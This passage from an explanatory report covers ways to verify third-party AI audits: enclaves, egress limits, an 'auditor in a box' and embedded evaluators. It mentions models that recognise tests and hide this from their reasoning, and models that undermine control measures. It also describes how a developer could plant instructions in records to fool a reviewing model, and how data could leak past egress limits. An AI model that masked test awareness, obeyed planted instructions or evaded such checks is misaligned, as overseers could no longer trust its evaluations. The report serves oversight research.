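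The second problem was the operating system for Google's enclave service, Confidential Space. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build and confirm that it came from the published code. The third problem was that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

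These would be smaller problems if the cloud provider were a neutral company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats the model's owner, the data's owner and the cloud provider as three parties with separate interests. The provider has to guarantee that the hardware measures the software correctly and that nobody can forge the attestation. According to the report, the assurance also fails if any one party controls the build, because that party could add a function that exposes another's data.

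In the Gemini test, Google owned the model, provided the cloud service, built the operating system and vouched for the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that enclaves are safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user. That assumption is reasonable when the cloud company has no interest in the test, but here it means trusting the developer, which double-blind evaluation was supposed to make unnecessary. A dishonest Google might not have needed the chip manufacturer's help, since its own code handled the prompts inside the enclave and AVERI could not read all of that code.

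There is no sign that Google did anything of the kind, and the setup protects the prompts much better than Google's usual interface would. An employee could include prompts sent through that interface in a training set without realising what they were. To get prompts out of the enclave, someone would have to write code to extract them or leave a serious bug. The trial's setup therefore protects well against accidental leaks but less well against a developer determined to cheat.

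The 2024 pilot had nearly the opposite strengths. It protected no real secrets, but it ran in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. Neither company owned the model or the test. A future audit of Gemini could also run in another company's cloud, but Google would then have to trust an enclave to protect its weights from a competitor that owned the machine.

Another option is to stay in Google's cloud and make more of the system open to inspection. For builds that aren't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using software to compare the finished program with its source code, or having an independent group build it. Either could help with the operating system. The proprietary Gemini code would be harder to check these ways, because Google would have to show the source to someone, though not necessarily to the auditor.

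None of this proves that the tested model is the one Google's customers use. The attestation in the Gemini paper covers the software, but Google itself streams in the weights, and the published procedure has no step that compares them with the deployed model's weights.

### What a more verifiable prototype cost

*Attestable Audits*, the University of Cambridge design with a public registry of results, does include the weights in what it attests. Its prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta had already published. The enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran on an ordinary processor, and they had so little memory that the researchers compressed each weight to four bits. They tested the model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content.

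The table compares the enclave with two machines without one. A token is a word or part of a word, and accuracy is the share of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
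| GPU without an enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of the GPU, and 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with just over eight minutes on the GPU.

Most of the gap comes from running without a GPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%, though it doubled the hourly price because it needed a larger machine. The Cambridge researchers expected a production version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary computing. Trask and colleagues say their system adds less than 5% to the computation, but they take that figure from NVIDIA and report no measurement from the Gemini test. Either increase would be affordable for a test of a few thousand prompts.

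Compression creates a different problem, because the audit applies to a model that customers may not be using. The Cambridge design can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. The seven-point gap in accuracy between the enclave and the GPU suggests they might not, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could process at once.

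Like the Gemini test, the prototype requires trust in the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, which is also the cloud provider. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly published serious weaknesses in enclave hardware, which implies that it deserves only limited trust. The Cambridge researchers suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware so that people can rely on the result from whichever maker they trust. This would make a false result harder to present as genuine, but it would also put the weights and the test on more machines, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

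## Can an auditor look inside a model without being able to copy it?

In the Gemini test, AVERI saw only the model's answers. Many auditors also want to study the numbers inside a model, which are much closer to what the developer is trying to protect. The designs below try to let auditors examine the weights while the model runs, without letting them take away the weights or enough other information to rebuild them.

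### Why answers are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others, makes the best-known case that auditors need more than black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading the answers. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the problem, an auditor can try only a limited number of prompts, and the choice of prompts reflects the auditor's own assumptions. Explanations of why a model gave a certain answer may also be wrong if the auditor knows nothing about the model's design.

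A newer reason to look inside a model is that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which specialises in detecting models that covertly pursue unintended goals, points out that this awareness does not always show up in a model's written reasoning. An auditor may be able to find it in the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. If a certain pattern of activations appears whenever the model treats a prompt as a test, the auditor can subtract that pattern while the model runs and see whether it behaves worse. Apollo Research notes that this technique, called steering, was used on Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

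*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model. AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the internals and substantial information. AL3, or white-box access, covers everything, including the ability to train the model further (fine-tuning). The paper suggests that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in abilities might need AL3. The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

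Time matters as well. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A black-box test that finds a dangerous ability is enough to show that the model has it, without access to the activations. Deeper access matters most when the test finds nothing, because the model may lack the ability or the auditor may have failed to elicit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows greater scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide that access. It also notes a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

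### An enclave with a narrow exit

A model shared with outsiders can leak. After Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, look for a way to give auditors access to a model without giving them a copy. They consider an attacker's abilities and intentions, since a careless auditor and a hostile government call for different defences. The measures they discuss include secure enclaves, controlled interfaces and bandwidth limits. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 workshop paper, develops a similar approach into a three-part design.

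The enclave holds the weights, with attestation as in the Gemini test. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the auditor's code selected signals from the model but not the raw weights. Finally, egress control limits what may leave the enclave, and how much.

McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a version of the interface by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. It would let an auditor record activations, steer the model, or measure how small changes to the input affect the output. If the model is divided into specialised parts called experts, the auditor could also see which experts handle which inputs.

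For example, suppose a developer says it has removed a model's knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. The model refuses to answer questions on the subject, but it may still have the knowledge and have only been trained to refuse. The auditor uses the interface to record one layer's activations on several thousand multiple-choice questions. Inside the enclave, the auditor's code trains a small classifier, called a probe, to pick the right answer from the activations. If the probe does much better than chance on questions it was not trained on, the model probably still has some of the knowledge. Only the probe's accuracy has to leave the enclave.

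The workshop paper includes a formal threat model and three ways of hosting the system, which distribute trust differently so that more developers might take part. If the developer runs the machine, the auditor is in AVERI's position of relying on the audited company's own cloud. If the auditor runs it, the auditor has physical control of hardware that holds the weights, which is a risk because enclave hardware has had serious weaknesses. The paper describes the hardware as ready for production use, but nobody has yet shown that the interface works as intended.

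### How much may leave

The table compares the sizes of different outputs to show why an egress limit can help. It assumes a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, and layers that each produce 8,192 activations per token.

| Output | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on 1,000 questions | 1,000 × 1 bit | 125 bytes |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 8,192 × 2 bytes × 1,000,000 | about 16 GB |
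| The weights, compressed to four bits each | 70 billion × ½ byte | 35 GB |
| The weights, uncompressed | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |

Malicious code would need 280 million tests to smuggle out even the compressed weights if each test can export only 125 bytes, but only three if each can export 16 GB. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole audit and not just to each test, much as a data clean room needs a budget that covers all queries.

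Volume is only a rough guide to what someone can reconstruct, though. The 16 GB of activations is a ninth of the model's size, but it only records how one layer responded to certain inputs, and nobody can run it as a chatbot. The same 16 GB could hold about four billion tokens of the model's ordinary answers, at four bytes each. A competitor could train an imitation on those, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with answers from its models, without any special access.

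Very small outputs can also reveal a secret, such as a model's internal dimensions, which an auditor can calculate from its next-word probabilities. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies a list of activations by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If there are 8,192 activations, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the matrix's 8,192 columns, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An auditor who collects 10,000 lists of scores and counts how many are linearly independent will get 8,192, the width of the model. The auditor's code could do this inside the enclave and export the answer in 14 bits.

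An egress rule therefore has to consider the kind of data as well as the amount. Hurel and colleagues developed a framework for this with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and elsewhere. Their Access–Risk Matrix pairs types of access, from ordinary queries up to access to the company's computing infrastructure, with security risks and gives each pairing an indicative severity. The parties then choose technical, procedural or contractual controls to match, and the framework assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

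Reading a model's internals poses a different risk from changing them. An auditor who reads activations may learn how to reproduce a capability, while one who can change the weights might plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. An enclave can address the second risk fairly easily by giving the auditor a temporary copy and discarding it afterwards, but the auditor will still remember what an exported result revealed.

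Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and that evidence about others is not public. The terms for levels of access are not settled either. They adopt Charnock and colleagues' three levels but place fine-tuning at the grey-box level, whereas Charnock and colleagues call it white-box access. A contract that grants "grey-box access" should therefore list the operations it includes.

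### What it cost on a large model

When Tlaie and Farrell wrote their paper in 2025, they did not know whether enclaves would work for models with billions of parameters. By June 2026, Pour Demain had run interpretability tools on GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave spanning eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the run tested feasibility and speed without putting a real secret at risk.

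The account comes from McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the "verifiable clean room". They report that the enclave added 33–38% to the running time with the tools attached, compared with about 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. Only the 33% figure is labelled GLM-5.1 in their results table.

The difference comes from how a GPU gets its instructions. An ordinary processor, the CPU, sends them one operation at a time, and generating one token takes hundreds of operations. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The interpretability tool, vllm-lens, uses hooks, small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. A replayed recording skips the hooks, so the tool has to turn recording off. Far more traffic then passes between the CPU and the GPU, and the enclave has to encrypt it.

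The post gives these timings for a run without the GLM-5.1 label:

| How the model ran | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One operation at a time, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One operation at a time, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The hooks themselves add very little time, but the percentages compare slow runs with other slow runs. The audit run takes 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as a normal run outside an enclave (0.445 seconds). This is mostly because the recording is lost, which would slow down the developer's own researchers too. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording for every layer that has no hook.

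Even a fivefold slowdown probably wouldn't stop developers from agreeing to this kind of audit, but they would want to know how well the egress controls withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. According to the post, Pour Demain demonstrated its access controls, but no attempt to break them is reported.

### Letting a language model read the evidence

An interface like this suits auditors who know what to measure. It helps less with questions such as whether a company followed its own safety policy, where the evidence is spread across documents and messages. People also have to approve the code for each new query, and Trask and colleagues found that this kind of work was the main bottleneck.

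An "auditor in a box" is meant to handle these cases. The two sides choose a language model they both trust, agree on its instructions, and run it in an enclave. The model reads the private material and releases only an agreed finding. For instance, if a developer had promised not to train its models on their own written reasoning, the box could check the training records every week and release a yes or no. Because ordinary code can restrict the output to one bit, a year of weekly checks would reveal at most 52 bits, whatever the model does with the records.

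If the finding is longer than a yes or no, the model may reveal more than it should. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system of this kind and found that an enclave alone does not prevent this, because the model can leak private material in its answers. They trained the model to resist repeating sensitive details word for word, and added a monitor that rewrites answers that paraphrase them. In their tests, leakage was negligible and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. Their threat model excludes side channels, such as timing, from which an attacker could infer secrets.

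If the box wrongly reports a violation, the developer will want to know why, and a one-bit answer doesn't include a reason. The developer could appeal with more evidence, but a dishonest developer could appeal repeatedly to learn what gets past the model.

The developer might also hide an instruction in the records for the model reviewing them to report no problems. Both sides will probably want an open model they can inspect, but the developer could then practise on its own copy until the trick works. A closed model makes this harder, but someone has to trust its maker. A model with a hidden bias towards one side could leak a fact about the records by raising a false alarm.

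The most serious weakness is that the developer supplies the records. A check run inside the box can correctly find no violation in them and still miss a training run that the developer left out. Someone has to find out what records exist and whether they are complete, which is difficult from outside the company.

### Putting people inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model. For example, an auditor cannot learn from the weights whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model is running. Yet most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for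 Frontier AI* (2026).

Embedded evaluators work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch models change during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to employees. An employee might mention something that may not be written down, such as a team skipping a test to meet a deadline.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave this sort of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have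 company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI's programme, announced on November 16, is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors working under different terms: METR, Apollo Research, and the research organisations Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them or their successors under control.

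Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week project due to begin in early December. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

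Transluce states that this is not "employee-level" access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it misses the commitment but welcomes the choice of partners and the work itself. The assessors can at least disclose some of the restrictions. Transluce plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research may explain the limits on its work. These disclosures should help readers judge how far to trust a clean report.

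Egress controls cannot stop embedded evaluators from remembering what they see. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker could also steal an evaluator's login or use one that still works after the job ends. Companies can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, personnel checks and cooling-off periods, but they must still rely on evaluators to keep their word.

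The evaluators also give up some protection. OpenAI provides the devices and infrastructure for Transluce's staff, so it may well be able to see what they run, which a double-blind evaluation was designed to prevent. There is still no settled system for funding this work, though Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities. There is also no standard for what embedded evaluators should see and how they should report it.

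Staff-like access could make an auditor in a box more useful. An evaluator working inside a company could find out where it keeps its training records, check that they are complete, and set up a question for the box to answer each week. The evaluator would have to return periodically, because the company might have moved the relevant work somewhere the box does not cover.
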